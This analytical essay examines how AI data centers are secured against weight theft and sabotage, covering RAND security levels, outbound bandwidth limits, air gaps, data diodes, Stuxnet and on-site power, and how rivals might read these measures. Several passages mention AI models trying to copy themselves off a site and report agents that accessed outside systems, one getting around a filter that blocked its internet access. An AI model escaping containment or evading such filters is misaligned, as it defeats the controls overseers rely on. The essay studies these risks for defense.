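The best way to handle the classification problem is to stop judging items one at a time. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. An analyst can estimate this by looking at both forces as a whole and the ground between them, without deciding whether a tank is offensive.

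For an AI site, the equivalent comparison is between what a rival must spend and risk to stop the work and what the owner has spent on protection. The example campus could be built in two ways, both with an air gap. The first version stands above ground and runs on the public grid, with no air defense. Its owner has shut out most hackers, but the rival could still halt the training by wrecking a few power transformers. The second has its own power plant, interceptors and a buried chip hall, and keeps copies of the model in other places. The rival can't stop the work there for long without spending or risking a lot. The air gap helps close the last easy route only in the second version.

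Looking at the whole site also reveals protection that a list of measures would miss, such as its location. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not kill large numbers of bystanders. A campus on the edge of a city has some protection even without extra concrete or interceptors, because the risk of killing so many bystanders would make a rival much more hesitant to fire at it.

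## Protection against theft

*Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports expert estimates that thieves took more than $100 million worth of AI data center components between June and October 2026. *AI-servrar är det nya guldet*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS that relays reporting by Wired, describes two cases in California in which robbers rammed the vehicles escorting trucks of AI equipment and then drove off with the trucks. Such thefts give owners a reason to hire guards that has nothing to do with a breakout.

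Anti-theft protection covers any measure that stops weights, chips or secrets from leaving a site. It is the easiest kind of protection for a rival to accept, at least while the likely thief is a criminal. But the most capable thieves work for governments, and an owner who tries to stop them also shuts out the rival's intelligence service.

### The five security levels

Most discussion of how well a developer guards its weights uses a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights and sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind their operations. Each security level (SL) is the protection a developer needs against one class of attacker and adds to the measures of the level below.

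| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the owner adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, a program to catch insiders |
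| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, vetting of investors, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

In 2024 the researchers thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Their experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best operation. A foreign analyst who learns that a site is at SL4 therefore knows which attackers the owner wants to stop, but can't be sure the defenses work against them.

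### Guards, staff and chips

At SL3, RAND wants at least two locked doors or manned checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines. Guards would sweep for intruders about once an hour and for hidden devices about once a month. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go much further in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from the AI companies. They want windowless, soundproofed rooms with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, interlocking double doors at every entrance, and shielding to stop eavesdroppers from recovering data from the faint radio signals that computers give off.

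Some rules for protecting AI facilities against theft come from the American government's standards for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. An analyst who recognizes this type of construction may wrongly conclude that an intelligence agency uses the building, when the owner has only followed the same standards.

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers of vetting, from basic checks up to interviews with the employee and the employee's references. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, so the task force leaves open whether private vetting is enough or whether developers will need classified contracts or new laws. A foreign rival that sees government officials vetting a company's researchers may think a commercial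 project has become a state one, even if the company only wanted help finding the rival's agents.

Custody of the chips differs because it produces records that an owner can show to outsiders. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers of advanced chips apply for licenses naming each chip and its recipient, and that officers visit data centers to compare the stock with the records. They would also add cameras that reveal tampering, and firmware that lets a chip estimate its location from signal delays to several known landmarks. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to tell whether a smuggler has taken the chip to another country. These measures are meant to keep chips from smugglers and terrorists, but a rival could also use an accurate count to work out the most computing the owner could do at a site.

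### Who can touch the weights

Researchers have to run, adjust and study the model, so its developer can't simply lock the weights away. At SL3, RAND would let staff use the weights without reading them, through software that returns the model's output and little else. This software needs careful design, because even a tool that displays a single weight could expose the whole model if someone ran it a trillion times. Copying the full model, for instance to set up a new data center, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

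RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell sharply, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in enclaves, which are isolated parts of an already air-gapped network. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. AI models can still write and run research experiments elsewhere on the network, under looser rules. The task force allowed this because its main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research. A rival would think such a developer was about to start an intelligence recursion. But weights are also most worth stealing at that point, so an owner could adopt the draft without planning a breakout. Adopting it does suggest that the owner expects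 to reach that point within a few years.

Thiergart and colleagues count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the site as an insider threat, and they note that the defenses against it largely overlap with those against foreign states. A government that fears a rival country's developer will lose control of its AI therefore has a reason to want these defenses at every site, including its rival's.

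### How fast the weights can leave

If an intruder gets past the guards and the software, the owner can still limit the speed of the connection out. This works well for model weights because the files are so large that a slow connection makes them take a long time to copy. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize terabytes or pass them on in conversation.

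The time a thief needs is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. With $S$ for the size in bytes and $r$ for the speed in bits per second,

$$t = \frac{8S}{r}.$$

The example campus has 2 terabytes of weights. A thief could copy them out in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives the owner more time to notice. If hardware limits the outbound bandwidth, an intruder who controls every computer behind it still can't raise the limit.

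But six months is too optimistic. RAND warns that a thief could keep only 4 bits of each weight and still have a good model. The campus stores 16 bits per weight, so that copy would be a quarter of the size. Part of a model may also be useful by itself, and thieves will probably find other ways to shrink the file. RAND therefore advises owners to assume that the useful file is at least ten times smaller than the stored one. One of its suggested limits is 400 kilobytes an hour, far below a megabit per second.

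| Outflow limit | Full copy (2 TB) | 4-bit copy (0.5 TB) | One-tenth size (0.2 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 19 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 570 years | 143 years | 57 years |

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota, such as 1 gigabyte, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. A lone thief at the example campus would need about 42 years to remove the 4-bit copy within this quota, but all 50 accounts together could remove it in ten months. The quota therefore works well against a single traitor but much less well against a hacker who has taken over many accounts.

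RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits would cripple legitimate work. The effect depends largely on what the site does. One megabit per second carries about 20,000 words of plain text every second, more than any research team can read. But if a million people are using a public chatbot and each receives ten words a second, the answers alone need 480 megabits per second. A thief who could hide the weights in that traffic could steal them in about nine hours. A tight limit suits a training site like the example campus, but the owner could not run a big public service under it.

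Limiting outgoing data does not protect the site from being disabled. The campus still depends on the same transformers and cooling plant, and a missile could still destroy it. A hacker who wants to corrupt the training has to send data in, which the limit doesn't prevent. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI that treats theft and sabotage as separate weaknesses. Gladstone claims that one $20,000 attack could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year, but it redacted the method, so outsiders can't check the figure.

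Strict weight security may make a site easier to disable. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave to one facility and have staff carry data on encrypted drives when a transfer exceeds the limit. They concede that this may rule out training a model across several distant sites. An owner who follows their advice gives thieves fewer targets but concentrates the work in one place that a rival can attack.

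A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without touching its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. American agencies said in September 2026 that six Chinese firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A rival who can't steal the weights of an owner's best model can still use this method to narrow the gap if the owner sells access to that model, but not if the owner keeps it for internal research.

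### Standards and practice in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 AI sites had no security standard of their own. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) found that governments mostly treated them as ordinary data centers. IAPS judged that the sites were not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states, and expected private firms to spend too little on security because other people would bear part of the harm from a theft.

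The available accounts of security in practice were discouraging. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fail even SL2. Gladstone cited a former OpenAI researcher who described two weaknesses that could let a state steal weights, and who said the company had left one of them open for months after staff reported it. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated.

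The draft SL5 standard came out in March 2026. In August, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) set out 262 controls that a developer could put in place within six to 12 months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that owners can build SL5 sites today with proven technology, but these sites would only run finished models, not train new ones, and would use fixed software and one-way data links.

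The US government's standards agency, NIST, also released a draft on AI data center security and took comments until 25 September. Compliance is voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST guidance ended up in government contracts.

Outsiders know much less about what companies have built. RAND would have had little reason to write a plan in August 2026 for reaching SL3 if most developers had already done so, so an analyst should probably assume that a determined state agency can still get into many sites.

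That may change if governments take over security. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a proposal to put CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, in charge of protecting models and data centers. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for Washington to treat the security of AI developers as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision. If IAPS is right about underspending, a company acting alone would rarely pay for SL5, and one that did would fail the marginal test. Under a government mandate, every site would tighten security at once, so an analyst could learn only from a site that went well beyond the requirements.

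### What the spies lose

Foreign spies can reassure their government as well as steal. If they read a developer's internal messages and find researchers complaining about customer deadlines and waiting weeks for experiments to finish, they can report that no intelligence recursion is under way. Their government may believe them more readily than it would believe the company. If the developer then vets its staff properly and secures its messages, the reports stop, and the government has to guess whether a recursion is under way.

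Hendrycks and colleagues want secure weights, but their deterrence regime also needs states to watch one another. They encourage states to improve their espionage, and note that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. In their nonproliferation chapter, they reconcile the two aims by recommending only moderate security against terrorists and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3. They accept that a rival superpower may steal weights because they consider it far worse for dangerous weights to become public, since terrorists could then get them and nobody could take them back.

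This is consistent, but few boards would knowingly accept it, because a foreign agency that can read a company's messages can probably use the same access to look for the weights or sabotage the next training run. The moderate level of security may also have to rise. IFP, an American think tank that wants a rapid national effort to reach SL5, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more dangerous. An owner who only keeps pace with criminals could then end up with defenses that also shut out foreign agencies, without intending to stop them from watching.

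Limiting the outflow of data partly solves this problem, because model weights are much larger than messages. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief would need centuries to take the model, but the same connection carries about 67,000 words an hour, and a spy can report in one sentence that a site has begun automated research. An owner who relies mainly on an outflow limit can therefore protect the weights against every kind of thief and still leave a rival some chance of learning what the site is for.

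An outflow limit cannot keep valuable ideas in while letting reassuring information out, because both are small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and notes that some of them can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. To protect them, an owner has to control what researchers say and to whom, which also restricts the conversations from which a spy would learn that nothing alarming is going on.

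### Whether inspection could replace espionage

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone". An AI system might examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the owner was building a destabilizing model. If this worked, the owner could keep out every spy and still reassure the rival. Inspection would also be safer than espionage, since an inspector's access need not give a saboteur a way in.

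Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspection as an addition to spying, and there are good reasons not to expect it to replace spying. Inspectors go where the owner takes them, so a government that has lost its spies may not find out that the important work has moved to another site. Hendrycks and colleagues also call the AI inspectors speculative.

Timing is a more immediate problem. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to its highest security level within six months of deciding to. Rival powers could easily need longer than that to agree on inspections. In the meantime, a rival would have neither spies nor inspectors at the site, and would know that the site follows a standard meant for developers close to automating AI research.

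The security rules would then get in the inspectors' way. Under the SL5 draft, visitors without the highest vetting need a constant escort, and nobody may bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones into the protected rooms. Foreign officials are among the people those rules are supposed to keep out. An owner who plans to admit them later should prepare for it before construction, because the task force doesn't expect builders to be able to retrofit such facilities quickly. Inspection may eventually do much of what espionage does now, but the owner can avoid a dangerous gap between the two only by having inspection working before shutting out the spies.

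### Keeping the purpose readable

The easiest step for an owner is to publish which security standard the site follows, and at what level. IAPS argues that a common standard would let companies credibly signal their security to investors, insurers and customers, and foreign governments can read the same announcement. Publishing this gives attackers little help, because they can already read the published standards and the owner can keep the details of the installation secret.

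The building rules in the SL5 draft depend on whether the owner is guarding only against theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage, theft of ideas and misbehaving AI. An owner can therefore make a more useful statement by saying that it has chosen the narrower set of threats. A rival will want proof, but it will know what to check.

The owner can also confine the strictest controls to a small enclave around the model weights, with a hard limit on outgoing data. This protects the model while the rest of the campus runs like an ordinary business, with foreign staff, visiting contractors and researchers who talk about their work.

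Tightening security early and on a published schedule also helps show that it is defensive. If a company announces in 2027 that it will reach SL4 in 2029, observers can infer little about its 2029 model from the change. A sudden lockdown just after a breakthrough looks much more like preparation for a breakout, even if the owner acted only because it realized how much there was to steal.

An analyst should suspect general secrecy when the restrictions spread to people and facts that have little to do with theft. The company may apply the rules for weight custodians to staff who have no access to the weights, or refuse to name any standard it follows. It may move its researchers to an isolated location, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect from a developer trying to shut out a superpower. Each step may be innocent, since a company with valuable ideas has commercial reasons to keep its researchers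 quiet. Fear of theft is a much weaker excuse for hiding whether a site serves outside customers or roughly how many chips it holds, because neither fact would help a thief steal the weights.

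## Cutting the training network off from the internet

Limiting outgoing data leaves the network connected, so a hacker can still send in harmful code or corrupted data. The obvious remedy is an air gap, which means that the computer system has no wired or wireless network connection to the outside world. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) adds that people must control any transfer and make it by hand. In practice, someone copies the data to a portable drive and carries it across, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains.

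Companies use the term "air-gapped" loosely. *Thomson* (2026), which describes one developer's training platform, calls a test cluster both air-gapped and firewalled, although a firewall is only useful where there is a connection to filter. An analyst who hears that a site is air-gapped still has to find out what crosses the boundary and in which direction.

### Weaker forms of isolation

The nearest thing to an air gap is a data diode, a device that can physically pass data in only one direction. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* puts permanently installed diodes one step below a true air gap on a five-step scale that starts with cloud-connected systems. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies in the US and elsewhere, recommends diodes for high-risk sites because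 misconfiguring them cannot restore two-way traffic. It also warns that a diode controls the direction of the data but not its contents.

The direction of a one-way link can help a rival judge whether the owner fears theft or sabotage. If the link only lets data in, thieves can't send the weights out through it, but a saboteur can still slip in corrupted data. If it only lets data out, the owner can export results and equipment readings, and nobody outside can send commands back. But a thief who is already inside could use it to export the weights. An owner who fears only theft should prefer the inward link. If an owner has installed only outward links, fear of sabotage is a more likely reason than fear of theft.

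A filtered gateway, which security engineers call a cross-domain solution, checks data before passing it in either direction. NCSC expects hardware to check the structure of untrusted data before any software reads it, because the software may have flaws. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* notes that defense and intelligence organizations have long used such gateways and the new guidance should make them easier to adopt. As more companies buy them, finding one at a commercial site will become weaker evidence of military involvement.

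A developer can also isolate only the training network and serve customers from a separate network connected to the internet. When it releases a model, it transfers the weights to the connected network. This suits a company that sells its models, but it protects only the training work and the unreleased models, because released models are on a network reachable from the internet.

### What isolation costs a developer

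A training collection of 20 trillion words, at six bytes a word, takes up 120 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. Screening the data is harder, because any file might contain text that someone planted to corrupt the model, and no staff could read them all. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding outside data in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it, and having people review what the software flags. They concede that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Agents that learn by using the live web would have to practice on stored copies instead.

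Software fixes have to wait too. In the enclaves that hold the weights, Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding, in which a researcher writes a few lines, runs them and looks at the result. Delaying fixes also creates a security risk. NCSC warns that operators who choose not to update their equipment leave it with known flaws, so an intruder who crosses an air gap may find the machines inside easier to attack than those outside.

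Remote staff can't log in from a laptop at home. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets a remote office, such as one in San Francisco, join the isolated network over an encrypted link, but the office must meet the same security rules as the data center. Each link needs two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. But the task force leaves open whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker. Its air gap surrounds the whole program rather than each site, so it includes cables that run between sites through places the owner doesn't guard.

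Cutting off the network would most disrupt training one model across several sites, because the draft allows bulk transfers out of an enclave only on encrypted drives. Suppose the example campus were split into two distant halves, and that its chips normally combine their results every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. A courier carrying a 2-terabyte drive each day would move as much data as a steady connection of 185 megabits per second, but the two halves could combine their results only once a day. The task force mentions such daily exchanges for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but calls the idea speculative.

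### Three reasons for the same gap

An air gap keeps thieves out more completely than a limit on outgoing data because it leaves a hacker abroad no connection to use. Preventing theft is most convincing as the reason for an air gap when the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service.

Owners also have a strong reason to keep AI models in. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test or in training had accessed outside computer systems without permission, and that some had broken into other organizations' systems. In some cases the companies had misconfigured the tests, and in another an agent got around a filter that should have blocked its internet access. Neither kind of failure would let an agent out of a network with no outside connection.

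Containing a model requires a different layout from protecting it against theft. The developer in *Thomson* uses a separate cluster for tests in which agents run code they have written. Agents there can't reach the internet or the company's internal systems, and ordinary training takes place elsewhere. An owner worried about what a model might do isolates the place where it acts, from the company's own network as much as from the outside. Preventing theft involves isolating the place that stores the weights, while preventing sabotage requires isolating everything the work depends on, including the cooling.

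A rival may still find containment alarming, since the most capable agents need the strongest containment and an owner about to start an intelligence recursion would need it more than anyone. Following the SL5 draft also doesn't prove that an owner wants to contain its models, because this version includes no measures designed specifically for misbehaving AI.

Whatever the owner's reason, disconnecting the training network deprives a rival of most of its means of remote sabotage, including covert ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at disabling AI projects by cyberattack so that they don't have to resort to missiles. They add that the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which makes many cyberattacks hard to detect.

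### Stuxnet

The most famous attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010. It infected control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which had no internet connection. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has formally admitted responsibility.

Natanz's isolation made the attack much harder. The attackers needed long preparation and detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and they could not log in to correct a mistake. The attack was still possible because an isolated site depends on people, suppliers and portable drives that cross the boundary. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* lists insiders and hidden channels among the concerns that remain at air-gapped sites.

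Data and equipment probably cross into a training site more often than into an enrichment plant, because a plant can run the same process for years while a developer keeps bringing in new data, code and chips. But a developer can restart a training run that goes wrong from a saved copy, whereas Iran had to replace broken machines. Iran also went on enriching uranium, so even a celebrated success only delayed its program. One case is weak evidence of how often such operations work, since the failures rarely become public.

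An operation like Stuxnet takes too long to prepare if a rival learns of a breakout with only weeks to spare. The rival needs to have an insider or hidden malware in place already, so an air gap gives it a reason to infiltrate the site before it knows whether it will want to attack. If the owner discovers the infiltration, it will look like preparation for sabotage, and the owner will tighten security further.

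### Does an air gap leave only missiles?

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if rivals can't sabotage a project, they can stop it only with missiles. In its example, a state might wrongly believe that its rival is training the most advanced system yet in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work, and consider firing on it. An air gap makes this mistake more likely because it keeps out not only saboteurs but also hackers who could have checked what was being trained there.

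How much danger an air gap adds depends on how well cyberattack would have worked without it. Suppose a rival is convinced that a breakout is under way and tries hacking first. Let $s$ be the chance that hacking stops the project, and $m$ the chance that the rival fires missiles if hacking fails. The risk of a missile strike is then

$$(1-s)\,m.$$

If $m$ is 10 percent and an air gap cuts $s$, the chance that hacking works, from 90 percent to 20 percent, the risk of a strike rises from 1 percent to 8 percent. If the air gap instead cuts $s$ from 30 percent to 10 percent, the risk rises from 7 percent to 9 percent. Nobody knows the true numbers, but the argument is strong only if cyberattack is a reliable way to stop a project without an air gap.

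*Against racing to AGI* observes that very few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. The paper treats this as evidence that deterrence may be unstable even without full immunity, which seems right. But the limited effect of past cyberattacks also means that an air gap takes less away from a rival than the argument about missiles implies.

An attacker facing an air-gapped network still has options other than missiles. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) ranks the ways China might attack American AI development by severity. It places unattributed physical sabotage between cyberattacks and missile strikes. Hired criminals might, for instance, cut fiber-optic cables or damage grid connections, and an air gap would not prevent that. It also ranks the assassination of leading researchers below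 missile strikes, so not all of the remaining options are mild.

A rival without good options may also do nothing. Delaney thinks China's willingness to attack falls steeply as the attacks become more severe, because states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while missile strikes on civilian AI projects would go far beyond current practice. In that case $m$ is small, and the air gap mostly weakens deterrence rather than causing a war. This benefits an innocent owner but leaves the rival worse off if the breakout is real.

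Immunity to cyberattack is also unlikely to last. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats security as a contest in which attackers adjust to what defenders do, so finding more flaws helps a defender only if it improves their position relative to attackers. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a large project might set so many AI systems to fixing bugs that even a leading state could not get in. Both could be right if the developer with the best models gets ahead for a time. Even a temporary lead would be dangerous, because the rival would lose its access just when it most feared a breakout.

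Delaney concludes that people who favor deterrence by sabotage should not pursue SL5, so that rivals can see more and carry out more effective cyberattacks. Few company boards would knowingly accept that, especially if it also left their own agents a way out. A joint off-switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues list among the ways to make deterrence more stable, would fit better with an air gap because it could cut the power without opening the training network. The owner would still need some assurance that the rival wouldn't use the switch merely to catch up.

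### What each design leaves exposed

Isolating the computers doesn't isolate the building's pumps, chillers and circuit breakers, which have their own control systems, known as operational technology. According to NCSC, hackers can often reach these systems because suppliers maintain them remotely and the equipment stays in use long after its makers have stopped issuing security updates. State hackers look for exposed systems, as do political activists who attack whatever they find.

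If cooling failed at the example campus, one gigawatt of heat would warm a reserve of 10,000 tonnes of water by 20 degrees Celsius in about 14 minutes. A hacker who stopped the cooling would therefore soon force the owner to shut down the chips, without accessing the training network.

An ordinary owner will want to prevent that too, and NCSC's advice is a useful guide to ordinary protection. NCSC advises that control systems start all connections from the inside, and that suppliers connect through a monitored intermediary, only when needed. An owner who does this is following the same advice as a power or water company. If the owner also ends all remote maintenance and keeps every specialist on site, the extra expense needs another explanation.

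The designs also differ in whether a monitoring device, agreed with a rival, could send out its readings.

| Design | What a hacker abroad might still reach | Whether an agreed monitor could report |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered gateway | The training network, by defeating the filter | Yes, continuously |
| Inward-only link | Training, through corrupted data or updates | Only if someone collects stored readings |
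| Outward-only link | Very little on the training network | Yes, continuously, and nobody could send commands back |
| Air-gapped training hall with connected building controls | Cooling, power controls, office messages and customer services | Yes for power and cooling, but stored readings only inside the hall |
| Air gap around a program with several sites | The public grid and the links between sites | Stored readings, or devices outside the boundary |
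| The same program with isolated building controls and its own power | Almost nothing | Stored readings only, unless the owner adds an outward link |

An owner who wants strong protection but is willing to let a rival monitor the facility should consider the outward-only link first, with a cap on its speed to protect the weights. It blocks remote sabotage about as well as an air gap and still lets a monitor report every minute. Stored readings are less useful in a crisis, because a rival may not be willing to wait a month for the next collection. With either method, both governments have to trust the monitoring device, which is a separate problem.

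### One hall or the whole program

An ordinary business might isolate a single data hall from the internet, but isolating a whole AI program suggests that the owner expects to do its most important work where outsiders can't see it. Several signs help distinguish the two cases.

- The share of the chips behind the gap. A small isolated cluster for testing agents points to containment. If nearly all the chips are isolated, containment of tests can't be the whole explanation.
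- Releases. A developer that keeps selling what it trains has to move weights regularly to a connected network. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as research becomes automated, a developer's best models will increasingly be worth more for internal research than for serving customers, so a developer that keeps training but stops releasing deserves attention.
- Where the researchers work. Isolating one hall leaves most of them in normal offices with connected computers. Isolating the program means building secure rooms in every city where they work.
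- Staff messages. If these move onto the isolated network, spies lose their easiest view of the project. The owner may only be protecting research ideas, but the weights don't require it.
- Links between sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer that might reveal training across several sites, though it warns that a competent adversary might evade them. Private cables and couriers with encrypted drives would also keep much of that traffic out of the providers' sight.
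- Building controls. An owner who cuts these off completely, along with the suppliers who maintain them, is protecting the site's ability to keep running.

How the owner handles the building controls is the best evidence of what it fears. Disconnecting a chiller from its manufacturer does almost nothing to stop a thief from copying the weights, and agents confined to a test cluster couldn't reach the chiller anyway. Disconnecting it does make training harder to interrupt, though the owner may be worried about activists or a hostile neighbor rather than a rival AI power.

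## Generating power on site

An attack on a distant substation can cut power to a site that relies on the public grid, stopping its chillers, pumps and chips, however well the owner has isolated the training network. Building a power plant on the campus removes that weakness. Developers in the United States are building dozens of such plants because they can't get a grid connection soon enough, but a rival might conclude that an owner who builds one expects sabotage and plans to keep operating through it.

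### How the largest sites get their power

Most data centers buy power from the grid and keep diesel generators for outages. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues wrote in *US Grid Constraints* (June 2026) that the grid still served most of the American data center load, but they expected the grid to fall behind.

The alternative is behind-the-meter power, which is generated on the customer's side of the grid connection, usually on site. AI campuses nearly always generate it from natural gas, either by burning the gas in turbines or piston engines or by converting it in fuel cells without burning it. By mid-2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had 1,498 megawatts (MW) of gas turbines running at its two Colossus campuses near Memphis, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the market research firm Cleanview. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had 360 MW of turbines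 and also drew on the grid.

Some campuses use no grid power. Stargate Frontier, which a developer is building for OpenAI near Abilene, will run entirely on its own gas engines, according to Cleanview. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that Texas has permitted 620 engines with a total capacity of 2,582 MW. Meta's 400 MW Socrates plant in Ohio also has no grid connection.

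A reactor next to the campus is still a plan for the next decade. Fermi America, a Texas developer, has announced four large reactors totaling 4.5 gigawatts (GW), but they are years from getting permits, and the company's first 2 GW will come entirely from gas. Small modular reactors are five to ten years away, according to The National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*.

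By October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 on-site gas plants at American data centers, with a planned capacity of over 115 GW. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives Cleanview's figures of 4.9 GW running and 15.8 GW under construction, together less than a fifth of that total. Forecasts differ on how much on-site power developers will finish. Haubert's *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (2026) expects it to make up about 36 percent of the capacity added in the United States from 2026 to 2030, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028. Even under the lower forecast, private power plants would be common at AI sites.

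### Why owners want their own plant

Connecting a data center to the grid takes up to seven years in the busiest part of Virginia. In Texas, large customers had requested 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW a year later. By August 2026 they had requested 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

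A private plant usually costs more than a grid connection, but waiting for the grid costs more than either. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or at least $10 billion a year for the example campus. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for gas generators with up to 1.7 GW of output, including engineering and construction. At that price, a 1-gigawatt plant would cost $2 billion, or about ten weeks of the campus's revenue. Fuel and running costs are extra, but an owner who gains even one year by building the plant comes out well ahead. The plant therefore passes the marginal test without counting any protection it gives against theft, terrorism or sabotage.

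Local rules can also encourage owners to generate power on site. The utility AEP Ohio makes data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request for 12 years, even if they use less. Ohio also approves on-site plants within 45 days, with no public hearing. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) reports that Virginia will require collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt for contracts signed from January 2027. A 1-gigawatt customer might therefore have to put up $1.5 billion. Six regional grid operators have proposed new rules for large customers, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) notes that the proposals differ on whether a project must bring its own power supply. An owner might therefore build a plant because a regulator required it.

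Texas shows how quickly such rules can change what gets built. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting for grid connections and halted approvals until it was finished. He called this a pause on all new data centers, but the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages most of the state's grid, said it could only delay connections of 75 MW or more. Campuses building their own plants could therefore continue. Whitney pointed out in *The grid's woes just got bigger in Texas* that the governor had paused only grid connections, and that this would probably drive developers off the grid.

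The exemption lasted seven weeks. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects, and KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) explains that these include permits for on-site power plants. The agency resumed work on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election, and approved about 5 GW of new on-site gas within days. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised another pause after taking office in January, so developers had good reason to hurry. The governor's race explains this rush better than an order from Washington for AI companies to prepare for a siege, but a foreign analyst who saw only the permits might suspect such an order.

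### What the plant protects and what it exposes

A campus with its own power plant can keep running when somebody hacks or bombs the public grid. This removes one of the overt steps on the sabotage ladder, or at least changes its target. A rival who still wants to cut the power has to attack the engines, switchgear or gas pipeline, all close to the campus.

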